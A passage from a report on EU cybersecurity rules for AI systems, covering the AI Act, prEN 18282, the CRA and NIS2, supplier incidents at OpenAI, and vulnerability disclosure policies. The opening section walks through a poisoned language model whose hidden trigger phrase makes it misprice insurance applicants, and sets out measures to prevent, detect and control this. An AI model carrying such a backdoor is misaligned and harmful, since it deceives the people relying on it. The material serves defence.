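For each of the five problems in Article 15(5), the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Suppose an attacker has published a language model that works normally unless a medical report contains an unusual phrase, in which case it treats the applicant as healthy. The firm downloads this model, trains it further on past applications and builds the pricing tool on it. The following measures show what the five headings could mean in this case, but are not the draft's own requirements.

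To *prevent* the attack, the firm has to keep the poisoned model out. It can download only from the publisher's own page, compare the file's hash with the published one and favour models whose training is well documented. A matching hash doesn't rule out poisoning by the publisher. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the hidden behaviour, because the firm's examples are unlikely to contain the phrase that triggers it.

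Under the draft's definition, *detecting* covers both successful and attempted attacks, during training or in operation. The firm could run every report through a second model from an unrelated publisher and investigate large differences between the two prices. This works even if the firm doesn't know the phrase, provided the same attacker hasn't poisoned both models.

Once the firm suspects poisoning, it has to *respond* quickly, for instance by turning off automatic pricing and warning the insurers. To *resolve* the problem, it has to replace the model, repeat its own training and recalculate the prices of affected policies. The firm should keep a tested alternative model to save time.

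The draft defines a *control* as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. For model poisoning, the table of contents calls this "impact limitation". The insurers could have an employee review every large policy and a random 5% of the others. If criminals submitted 40 applications for smaller policies with the hidden phrase, the chance that at least one would be reviewed is:

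1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A single fraudulent application would have a 95% chance of avoiding review, so random checks are poor at stopping an individual attack, though they are good at exposing repeated ones. The calculation also depends on the reviewer noticing the wrong price.

The draft also has separate headings for tests of resistance to poisoning and for events in the system's life that trigger new tests. Because such tests can easily miss a hidden phrase, the controls are more important for a pre-trained model than for one the provider trained itself.

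### Why the draft leaves out conventional flaws

The introduction states that the draft "focuses exclusively on AI-specific cybersecurity aspects". It does not cover the conventional requirements that still apply to the infrastructure beneath an AI system. DIN's project page for the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, confirms this limit.

The draft therefore does not set out what to do when a scanner finds a CVE entry for the pricing tool's copy of vLLM. Its table of contents has no heading for patching, SBOMs or reports to maintainers. An informative annex, which sets no requirements, recommends good software engineering and including AI in the organisation's information security management. Following this advice may lead a provider to the right process, although the annex does not describe that process.

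The division exists because other standards and established practices already address ordinary software flaws. Repeating them in an AI standard could create two sets of instructions for one library, which might diverge as each committee revised its own text. The division also lets the committee concentrate on poisoning and adversarial examples, which have less established guidance. The European Union takes a similar view in the recitals of the 2026 amendment, which describe the AI Act's requirements as complementing existing product laws by addressing risks inherent to AI.

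A single attack can cross this division between conventional and AI-specific threats. For example, intruders could have used the Hugging Face tokens exposed in the Ray attacks to replace a company's published model with a poisoned one, which would have turned a conventional attack into model poisoning. A single pickle file can also both run malicious code when opened and contain poisoned weights.

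Recital 76 of the Act supports this objection. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, attackers can target training data and models or exploit flaws in the underlying infrastructure, and providers should take that infrastructure into account as appropriate. The Commission also seems to have wanted a broader standard at first. The original proposal for prEN 18282, available in *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems* from BSI (the British standards body, not the German agency), quotes an early version of the Commission's request. That version called for measures against attacks on "digital assets or the underlying ICT infrastructure" as well as on data and models, and for the standard to take account of the planned Cyber Resilience Act.

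The division is reasonable as long as a provider applies other rules to everything the draft leaves out. Treating the draft as sufficient for compliance with Article 15(5) is dangerous, because a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance only for the requirements it covers. Even if the EU's Official Journal eventually cites prEN 18282, a provider that follows it perfectly but leaves an exploitable copy of Starlette in its system will not have shown that the system resists attacks.

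### How the Cyber Resilience Act can fill the gap

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system within that Act's scope can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* is a law firm's copy of the article, which sets three conditions:

- The product meets the Act's essential requirements for security, including the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale and the rule on secure default settings.
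- The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities, including those on SBOMs and disclosure policies.
- The EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's signed statement that the product complies, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Because of the last condition, a manufacturer can't ignore poisoning just because it has patched its libraries. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The small firm could therefore use prEN 18282 for the downloaded model and the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements for vLLM, and combine the evidence in one declaration.

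Article 12 covers only cybersecurity, so the firm must still show separately that the tool is accurate and robust. The AI Act's assessment procedure also generally applies. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including insurance pricing, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside examiner, so the reliability of the declaration depends on the firm's own checks.

The 2026 amendment also put the link in Article 42(3) of the AI Act. According to the amendment's recitals, this was meant to make the rule more visible without changing how the laws work together.

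The firm can use Article 12 if insurers install the pricing tool on their own servers, but generally not if they only open it in a browser, because the Cyber Resilience Act then doesn't apply. The AI Act still requires the hosted tool to resist conventional attacks, but the firm can't use Article 12 or prEN 18282 to show that it does. It has to assemble its own evidence, perhaps using a general information security standard or ETSI EN 304 223. This is a serious gap, since providers offer many AI systems only as hosted services.

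### Supplier controls in the quality management standard

The quality management standard EN 18286 covers part of what is missing, whether or not a system is hosted. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for keeping their systems compliant. The supplier rules described below come from the public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). That draft dates from October 2025, and the final standard may word the rules differently.

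The draft covers software, hardware, data and services from outside suppliers. As in ETSI's standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Subject | Force | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Shall | Set written criteria, based on the supplier's ability and record, the effect on the AI system and the risk |
| Monitoring suppliers | Shall | Check their performance, use the results to re-evaluate them and keep records |
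| Extent of control | Shall | Define the controls on both the supplier and the component, and decide how to verify the component |
| Security by design | Should | Tell suppliers what is expected, with a reference to prEN 18282 |
| Vulnerabilities | Should | Tell suppliers of any requirements for "the absence of known vulnerabilities and disclosure of future vulnerabilities" |

The last row is the closest either draft comes to addressing known vulnerabilities in components, and it is only a recommendation. It covers what the provider tells the supplier, not what the supplier then does. A firm could meet the mandatory rules with a careful selection procedure without ever asking its data or cloud company to disclose new flaws.

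The reference on security by design gives little help with ordinary software, because prEN 18282 leaves out conventional security. A supplier that followed the reference would find measures against poisoning but apparently nothing on whether a dashboard should require a password, so the provider has to write that requirement itself.

Controls on the component are more useful than controls on the supplier when the supplier is a volunteer. The small firm can't audit Starlette's maintainer, but it can pin the version it uses, scan it for known vulnerabilities and test each update. The draft also requires procedures to identify and act on new risks after a system is on the market. A newly published flaw in vLLM could be such a risk if it endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In a note on version tracking, the draft mentions an SBOM as one possible record.

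### Reporting harm instead of exploitation

The AI Act also requires providers to report *serious incidents*, but this duty depends on harm. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the October 2025 draft, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. They must report once they have found a causal link, or a reasonably plausible one, between the system and the incident.

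A "severe incident" under the Cyber Resilience Act is different from a "serious incident" under the AI Act, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies even if nobody suffers harm. Suppose intruders use a flaw in vLLM to mine cryptocurrency on an insurer's server. If the pricing tool is installed software, the firm has to report the exploited flaw within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the AI Act it probably has nothing to report, because the intruders did not harm anyone or change any prices. If they had caused the tool to discriminate unlawfully against applicants with a disability, both duties could apply.

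### The postponed dates and the status of the standards

High-risk systems were originally due to start complying in August 2026. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the requirements. The new dates are:

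- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as the pricing tool
- 2 August 2028 for AI with a safety function in products that already have their own EU safety laws

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first of these dates. The gap is unlikely to matter much, but a firm that plans to launch a high-risk product between the two dates should not rely on Article 12 alone.

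A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A pricing tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. A security patch should not normally count as a significant design change, but replacing a poisoned model might, which could give a provider a reason to avoid the more thorough repair.

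CEN-CENELEC announced the quality management standard, EN 18286, as the first published standard to support the AI Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. Its public enquiry ended on 15 July 2026 in Germany and on 30 July in Denmark, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). DIN's project page lists no version later than the one from May. The quality management standard took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited around May 2027, roughly seven months before the first high-risk systems have to comply.

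Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), delayed AI standards can skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, objections to its narrow scope will not change the first edition. The quality management standard did go through a final vote, so it is not certain that the committee will skip it for prEN 18282.

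On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness from the bodies that write these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). One practical obstacle for a small provider is that it has to buy the draft to find out what the five measures against model poisoning require.

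## Suppliers of a hosted AI service: OpenAI's incidents of 2023 and 2025

Users of a hosted AI service never receive its software, so they can't scan it or install patches. For the same reason, the Cyber Resilience Act mostly does not cover such services. Users therefore depend on the provider and its suppliers. OpenAI has described two failures that began with a supplier. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library showed some ChatGPT users other people's data. In November 2025, an attacker copied data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used one of OpenAI's websites.

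### How ChatGPT showed users other people's data

ChatGPT's servers kept copies of users' information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so they didn't have to query the main database for every request. The cache ran on Redis, an open-source data store, and the servers accessed it through the Python library redis-py. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how the library mixed up users' data.

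Opening a new connection for each request takes time, so redis-py keeps a pool of open connections and reuses them. On each connection, it sends a request, reads the reply and returns the connection to the pool. Suppose a server requests Anna's account details and then cancels the request before reading the reply. Redis still sends Anna's details, which stay unread on the connection. If the server then uses that connection to request Ben's details, it reads Anna's instead, and the next request on the connection reads Ben's.

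Usually the misplaced reply had the wrong type, so the server reported an error and the user had to try again. When the type matched, the server treated the data as valid and showed it to the wrong person.

Such cancellations were rare until 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, when OpenAI accidentally caused many more by changing its server. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline later that day. Some users had seen the titles of another user's chats, and possibly the first message of that user's new conversation.

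The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and postal addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI did not say how many people this was. It believed that very few of them had their data seen, because another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page at the wrong moment.

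### How the maintainers learned of the flaw

OpenAI reports that it sent the library's maintainers a patch as soon as it had identified the bug. But other people had already described the problem in public. On 7 February, merunes-goldman (2023), in *[Bug] Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations*, reported that cancelling one kind of command could hold up the next.

On 17 March, three days before the outage, *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023) showed that the problem affected other commands too and could return the wrong data. The report included a short program that requested one value from Redis and received another, and it proposed closing the connection whenever a program cancelled a request as a fix. A week later, drago-balto confirmed that this bug had caused the ChatGPT outage. The report does not name an employer, so it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew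 of the flaw before 20 March.

Neither user reported the flaw privately, which coordinated vulnerability disclosure would require. They may have seen it as an ordinary reliability bug, since both found it while writing normal programs. Still, before a fix existed, anyone could read how to make the library return the wrong data.

The first repair, version 4.5.3, protected only pipeline operations, which send several commands together. In redis-py's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, drago-balto showed that single commands were still vulnerable, using a test that delayed traffic by a tenth of a second so that the cancellation reliably triggered the bug. The maintainers welcomed the test and extended the fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023) lists versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 as repaired, under a second identifier, CVE-2023-28859.

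The original identifier, CVE-2023-28858, became public on 26 March, six days after the outage. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), MITRE created the record in response to reports about ChatGPT. A provider that checked redis-py against the CVE catalogue on 19 March would have found no entry for this flaw. It could have found the bug report on the project's page, but few providers can follow the bug reports of every library they use.

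Even the finished record might not have prompted quick action. OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) gives the flaw a score of 3.7, or "low". The formula is the same as for Starlette, but this attack counts as complex because it depends on timing, which lowers one factor from 0.77 to 0.44. The only harm is a "low" loss of confidentiality:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22

Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

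The sum of 3.63 rounds up to 3.7, which is a fair score for the library on its own. But OpenAI used the library to fetch personal data for so many people that even an unlikely mix-up would happen to some of them.

After the outage, OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This is a good example of security by design, because it also protects users from other flaws that mix up replies, including undiscovered ones. OpenAI could have built this check without knowing about redis-py's bug.

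### The Mixpanel breach

Mixpanel supplied analytics for platform.openai.com, where developers manage their use of OpenAI's models. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025) states that the company detected a "smishing" (text-message phishing) campaign on 8 November 2025. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset.

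Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but neither company gives the date of that message. On 25 November, 16 days after learning of the export, Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data. OpenAI published its account and began notifying customers the next day. The long delay was therefore in getting the data, which OpenAI needed to work out whom to warn.

The dataset could include:

- the name and email address on the account
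- the user's approximate location, based on the browser
- the operating system and browser
- the websites that had referred the user
- organisation or user IDs

The exposed data did not include chats, requests to the models, passwords, access keys or payment details. The main danger was further phishing. An attacker who knows a developer's name, email address and organisation ID can write a convincing message that seems to come from OpenAI and asks for an access key.

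OpenAI has not said how many people the breach affected. At first it mentioned only users of the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. On 19 December it added that the breach had affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. It had notified these users along with everyone else affected.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* notes that Mixpanel disclosed no technical information about the intrusion. In its statement, Mixpanel listed the steps it took afterwards, such as resetting every employee's password and hiring forensic investigators, but did not explain how a text-message campaign led to an export of customers' data. Other companies could learn little from the statement about whether their own suppliers had the same weakness.

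OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. It did not publish the new requirements or describe the checks it had made on Mixpanel before the breach, so outsiders can't judge how much has changed.

The most useful precaution would have been to keep names and email addresses from reaching Mixpanel, which OpenAI could have done without inspecting the supplier. An analytics service can usually count visits and clicks with a random identifier for each user. Without names and email addresses, the stolen data would have been much less useful for phishing.

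### Learning of a supplier's incident

The best-documented supplier incident to affect AI developers in 2026 was the LiteLLM compromise, which led to the breach at Mercor, which supplies training data. Analytics tools have also remained a weak point for hosted services outside AI. Cypress (2026), which sells software-testing tools, told customers in August about an incident affecting Metabase, an analytics tool it used internally.

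Suppliers don't always tell customers that an attack has affected them, so an up-to-date list of suppliers can be more useful than a promise of notification. When the sales software company Salesloft disclosed an attack on its Drift product in August 2025, the search software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected. Elastic investigated anyway because it knew it used Drift, and found that the attack had exposed one of its email accounts.

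### Code the provider runs and systems it can't inspect

The two OpenAI incidents called for different checks:

| | redis-py, 2023 | Mixpanel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the component | OpenAI, on its own servers | Mixpanel |
| Cause | A bug in the library, made worse by a change at OpenAI | An attacker inside Mixpanel's systems |
| What OpenAI could examine beforehand | The source code and public bug reports | Whatever Mixpanel agreed to show |
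| How OpenAI could have limited the harm | Check that each reply belongs to the right user | Send less data |
| Who could repair the problem | OpenAI for itself, the maintainers for everyone | Only Mixpanel |
| How OpenAI identified the people affected | From its own logs | From the dataset Mixpanel sent |

A software bill of materials would have listed redis-py and its version. It might also have shown that a web page contained Mixpanel's tracking code, but not which Mixpanel employees could export the data or how they logged in. A provider has to ask the supplier for such details, and can rely on the answers only if the contract makes them binding.

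But a contract would not have helped with redis-py, which OpenAI used free of charge. OpenAI had to watch for flaws itself, test the library under its own conditions and help fix them.

### What binds the provider of a hosted service

The main EU cybersecurity law for hosted services is Directive 2022/2555 (NIS2), which each EU country implements through national law. It generally applies to organisations in listed sectors that have at least 50 staff, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million.

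AI is not a sector on that list. A hosted AI service is most likely to qualify as a cloud computing service, which the directive defines as remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. This definition fits a company renting out access to large models better than one offering a single assistant in a browser, so some providers will need legal advice. The authorities of one country are responsible for each cloud provider, normally the country where the company mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions.

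Article 21 requires organisations to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers and service providers, according to EUR-Lex's consolidated text. When choosing measures, they must consider "the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier", the quality of its products and its security practices, including how it develops software.

A supplier's vulnerabilities can include more than software flaws with CVE numbers. At Mixpanel, the weakness may have been an employee who trusted a text message. A provider that only searched the CVE catalogue for its suppliers' names would miss much of what the article covers.

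The article requires the provider only to take vulnerabilities "into account", not to ensure that there are none, and it covers only "direct" suppliers. If the small firm from the earlier examples builds its assistant on OpenAI's models, OpenAI is its direct supplier and Mixpanel is not, even though the stolen dataset could have included the names and email addresses of the firm's engineers.

Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents, with the same deadlines as for severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Where appropriate, the organisation must also tell the users of its service about the incident.

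NIS2's reporting duty can cover an accident like the one with redis-py if the damage is serious enough, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited flaws applies only when a malicious actor is involved. NIS2's rules did not yet apply in March 2023, but if a similar leak happened today, a hosted service might have to report it while the maker of installed software might not.

Small providers outside NIS2 must still follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It requires them to have a contract with every company that processes personal data on their behalf, and that company must report a breach to them without undue delay. They then have 72 hours to inform the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These rules apply to suppliers like Mixpanel, but not to suppliers that handle no personal data. Article 25(4) of the AI Act also requires written agreements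 with suppliers, but only for high-risk systems.

### The contract terms in Regulation 2024/2690

Article 21 does not explain what to put in a contract. For some organisations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) does. It applies directly to these groups covered by NIS2:

- cloud computing, data centre and content delivery services
- managed service and managed security service providers
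- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
- domain name services and registries
- trust services, such as those that issue electronic signatures

Other organisations under NIS2 can use the regulation as guidance, according to DLA Piper's *NIS2 Directive explained part 3* (2025). ENISA published practical advice on the regulation in June 2025.

The regulation requires written criteria for choosing suppliers, which must cover a supplier's security practices, its ability to meet the buyer's specifications, the quality and resilience of its products, and the buyer's ability to switch suppliers. OpenAI could drop Mixpanel within weeks because it didn't need analytics to run its models. A firm that relies on one company for its only model would find it much harder to switch.

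The regulation then lists eight subjects for the contract. The right-hand column gives an invented example of what each could have meant for a customer of Mixpanel. The regulation may not apply to OpenAI.

| Subject of the term | Example |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requirements | Staff who can export customer data log in by a method that resists phishing |
| Training and skills of the supplier's staff | Regular practice in recognising fraudulent text messages |
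| Background checks on the supplier's staff | Little use here, since nothing suggests that an employee was the attacker |
| Notice of incidents without undue delay | A message to the customer soon after 9 November |
| A right to audit, or to receive audit reports | An independent report on who can export data |
| Handling of vulnerabilities that threaten the buyer | Prompt repair of flaws in Mixpanel's own software |
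| Subcontractors | The same requirements for any company that stores data for Mixpanel |
| Duties when the contract ends | Return or deletion of the customer's data |

The last term is easy to forget, but a provider that leaves a supplier after a breach may still have years of data on the supplier's systems. That data remains exposed until the supplier deletes it.

The notification term requires notice of an incident but sets no time limit for handing over the affected data. A supplier could announce on the first day that it was investigating and then take 16 days to identify whose data it had lost. A buyer should therefore ask for two deadlines, one for the notice and one for the data.

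The buyer must include these terms only "where appropriate", and should record its reasons if it decides that one is inappropriate or infeasible. An organisation too small to meet some requirements may use other measures with the same purpose, such as closer monitoring.

The regulation also covers components like redis-py. A covered organisation must watch for news of vulnerabilities in its own systems, scan those systems where appropriate and deal promptly with flaws critical to its operations. If it leaves a flaw alone, it must document why. It must also have a process for obtaining information about the hardware and software components of products and services critical to its security. An SBOM from the supplier would be a natural way to provide this information, although the regulation doesn't mention SBOMs.

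Finally, the organisation must keep a register of its direct suppliers, with contact points and what each one provides. Elastic's response to the Drift attack shows why such a register is worthwhile.

### Proposed changes in 2026

The European Commission wants to change some of these rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 20 January, would amend NIS2 in three ways that matter for supplier checks:

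- The Commission would write guidelines on the security requirements that organisations pass on to suppliers, so that they don't impose undue obligations on companies outside NIS2.
- Countries could no longer add stricter requirements of their own where an EU regulation such as 2024/2690 sets the details.
- Organisations could use a European cybersecurity certificate as evidence that they comply.

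In *EU to revamp cyber legislation*, the law firm Linklaters expects the guidelines to standardise questionnaires for suppliers, many of whom have probably had to answer a large number in different formats.

The proposal accompanies a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. In September, *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) still described that revision as a proposal. A separate plan would let organisations report incidents under several laws through one entry point, run by ENISA. A provider that suffered a breach like Mixpanel's could then avoid sending similar reports to different authorities. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on this plan. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) makes clear that this is a position for negotiations,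 not a final law. For now, providers should plan their contracts around the existing rules.

### The model clauses for public buyers

Public bodies that buy AI can also use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses, which a network of public buyers supported by the Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI.

The full version's cybersecurity terms follow Article 15 of the AI Act. The supplier promises a level of security that suits the system's purpose, including protection against AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. Regulation 2024/2690 doesn't mention such attacks, so a city council buying a system to assess benefit claims would have good reason to use the clauses.

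The clauses leave matters such as payment and liability to the main agreement, and they focus on the AI system itself. For a contract with a company like Mixpanel, which supplied no AI to OpenAI, the terms in Regulation 2024/2690 are a better starting point.

### Six questions for a supplier

The following questions and contract terms are based on the incidents and rules above. Their wording and time limits are suggestions. The numbers in the last column refer to the annex of Regulation 2024/2690.

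| Question | Contract term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which of our data will you hold, and do you need all of it? | The supplier receives only the listed data and deletes it within 30 days of the contract's end | Mixpanel breach; 5.1.4(h) |
| Who can export our data, and what happens if someone tricks them? | Staff with this access use phishing-resistant logins, and large exports need a second person's approval | Mixpanel breach; 5.1.2(a), 5.1.4(a) |
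| When will you tell us about an incident? | First notice within 48 hours, and a list of the affected records within seven days | The 16-day wait for Mixpanel's data; 5.1.4(d) |
| Which components does your service contain, and how do you track flaws in them? | The supplier keeps a component list, repairs serious flaws by agreed dates and tells the buyer if it can't | redis-py bug; 5.1.4(f), 6.1.2(c) |
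| Who besides you has checked your security? | The buyer receives a new independent report each year, including any failed tests | 5.1.4(e) |
| Which other companies will handle our data? | Subcontractors accept the same terms, and the buyer hears of new ones a month in advance | 5.1.4(g) |

The first question should come first because its answer can make the others less important. Suppose the small firm hosts its assistant and uses an analytics company to see which functions the insurers' staff use. If the firm replaces each person's name with a random number before sending any data, and keeps the key to itself, a breach at the analytics company would reveal little. The firm can then spend more time checking the company that runs the language model, which has to receive customers' questions in full.

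For open-source components, the firm can ask itself the fourth question about its own service. For redis-py, a good answer would have included a test in which many users cancelled requests at once.

### What questionnaires and certificates can predict

The case for questionnaires is that they make a supplier examine its own practices and give the buyer a written statement to rely on later. They can also reveal plain failures, such as having no procedure for reporting incidents. It is much less certain that good answers predict fewer breaches.

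The Mixpanel case can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published what it asked or what Mixpanel answered. To find out, researchers would have to collect many suppliers' answers and compare them with later breaches. They would also have to allow for suppliers' size, since large suppliers attract more attacks and may give better-written answers.

The form of the questions probably matters. Almost any established company can truthfully say that it trains staff to recognise phishing, but that doesn't show whether an attacker who deceives one employee can get access to thousands of records. If a customer instead asks to see what happens when someone requests a full export, the company will find it harder to give a standard answer, and the demonstration will test the safeguard that would have mattered at Mixpanel.

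The advantage of a certificate is that someone other than the supplier has examined the evidence. But the examiner looks at a defined part of the company over a limited period, so a buyer should check that the certificate covers the service it uses. The European Commission promotes certificates mainly to reduce the cost of compliance, which is a reasonable aim but isn't evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

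### Small buyers and large suppliers

Small buyers often can't negotiate such terms. A ten-person firm that signs up for a large company's model usually accepts standard terms on a web page, and the supplier has little reason to change them for one small customer.

Suppliers also have practical reasons to refuse individual treatment. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers (Jungco, 2025, *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*). If each one audited the company for one day, one after another, the audits would take about 44 years at 250 working days a year. For most buyers, receiving audit reports is therefore more realistic than a right to inspect.

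A small firm can still follow ETSI's advice and look for the answers in what the supplier publishes, including its list of subcontractors. If the supplier's terms commit it to giving notice of incidents only "without undue delay", the firm can promise to tell its own customers within 24 hours of hearing about a breach, which it controls, but should not promise notice within 24 hours of the breach itself.

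The firm can take other precautions without the supplier's agreement. It can send less data, give each supplier a separate access key that the firm can cancel immediately, and follow the supplier's public security notices. It can also keep a second model ready so that it can switch if the first supplier's answers, or its conduct after a breach, are unacceptable.

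## How AI developers disclose the flaws they find: the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023, OpenAI traced the redis-py flaw only after the flaw had disrupted ChatGPT. AI developers now use their models to search other organisations' software for vulnerabilities, and they have found thousands in 2026. Providers that build on this software depend on how the AI developers handle the findings, because publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as users.

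AI developers have two kinds of policy on vulnerabilities. An *inbound policy* explains how outsiders can report flaws in the developer's own products, while an *outbound policy* covers flaws the developer finds in other people's software.

### Inbound policies

OpenAI's policy for researchers sets out which tests it permits, how to request authorisation and how to communicate securely. OpenAI keeps their reports confidential and agrees a publication date with them once it has fixed or contained the flaw. It generally assigns a CVE identifier to a vulnerability in software it distributes, but not to one on its own servers. Users can't patch those servers, so they don't need an identifier to find the right update. But a customer checking OpenAI as a supplier can't conclude from an empty CVE search that the company's hosted services have had no flaws.

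Anthropic promises to evaluate good-faith reports promptly and runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays researchers for reports. In one version of the terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission. Maintainers who receive Anthropic's own reports have less control, since they can ask for more time but can't normally stop publication.

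### Outbound policies

OpenAI announced its outbound disclosure policy in June 2025, and its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives the growing abilities of AI systems as the reason. Under the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each flaw that an automated system finds. OpenAI then reports the flaw privately to the supplier or maintainer and usually publishes only with their explicit consent.

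OpenAI does not commit to a fixed deadline for disclosure. It may publish without the maintainer's consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if it can't reach the maintainer, or if the maintainer has not acted diligently or seems unlikely to. Other grounds include legal duties and the public interest. OpenAI may also inform public bodies such as CISA. These exceptions are broad, and OpenAI decides when they apply, so a maintainer can't tell from the policy how long a flaw will stay private.

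Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test, and currently sets a 90-day deadline. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

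Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, popularized the 90-day deadline. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces the affected supplier, the product and the deadline's expiry date within a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. This early notice lets downstream companies prepare for a patch, a chance that the many projects that depended on Starlette did not have.

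| | OpenAI | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | Supplier or maintainer | Supplier or maintainer | Supplier or maintainer, with a brief public notice within a week |
| Deadline for a fix | None | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest | 90 days |
| Extension | Not needed | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | 14 days if a patch is close |
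| Flaw under attack | May publish without consent | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | 7 days |
| Full details after a patch | No set wait | Generally 30 days later | 30 days later, if the patch met the deadline |
| No reply | May publish or inform authorities | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline | Publication at the deadline |

Anthropic can depart from these dates for flaws that are unusually hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical specification that many products follow. If it disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's rating.

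Starlette's maintainer rated the flaw moderate and released a patch 106 days after the private report. Under Anthropic's new policy, the deadline would have been 45 days, or 59 with an extension. Even with the extension, Anthropic could have published the flaw 47 days before users could install a patch. With a 90-day deadline and the same extension, the gap would have been two days. But the maintainer had proposed a patch after 25 days, and a firm deadline might have led to an earlier release.

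Anthropic has not always met its own deadline. Some high- and critical-severity flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished. In November it gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it plans to publish the reports.

### What Project Glasswing has found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 by June. Outsiders can't check that figure, because companies often repair their own products without publishing every flaw.

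Anthropic's own searches of open-source software are easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with the following counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Everything the models flagged, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined, about 17% |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
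| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports on confirmed flaws |
| Reported without this review | 3,225 | Reports that may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | 71% of all 5,087 reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of all reports |

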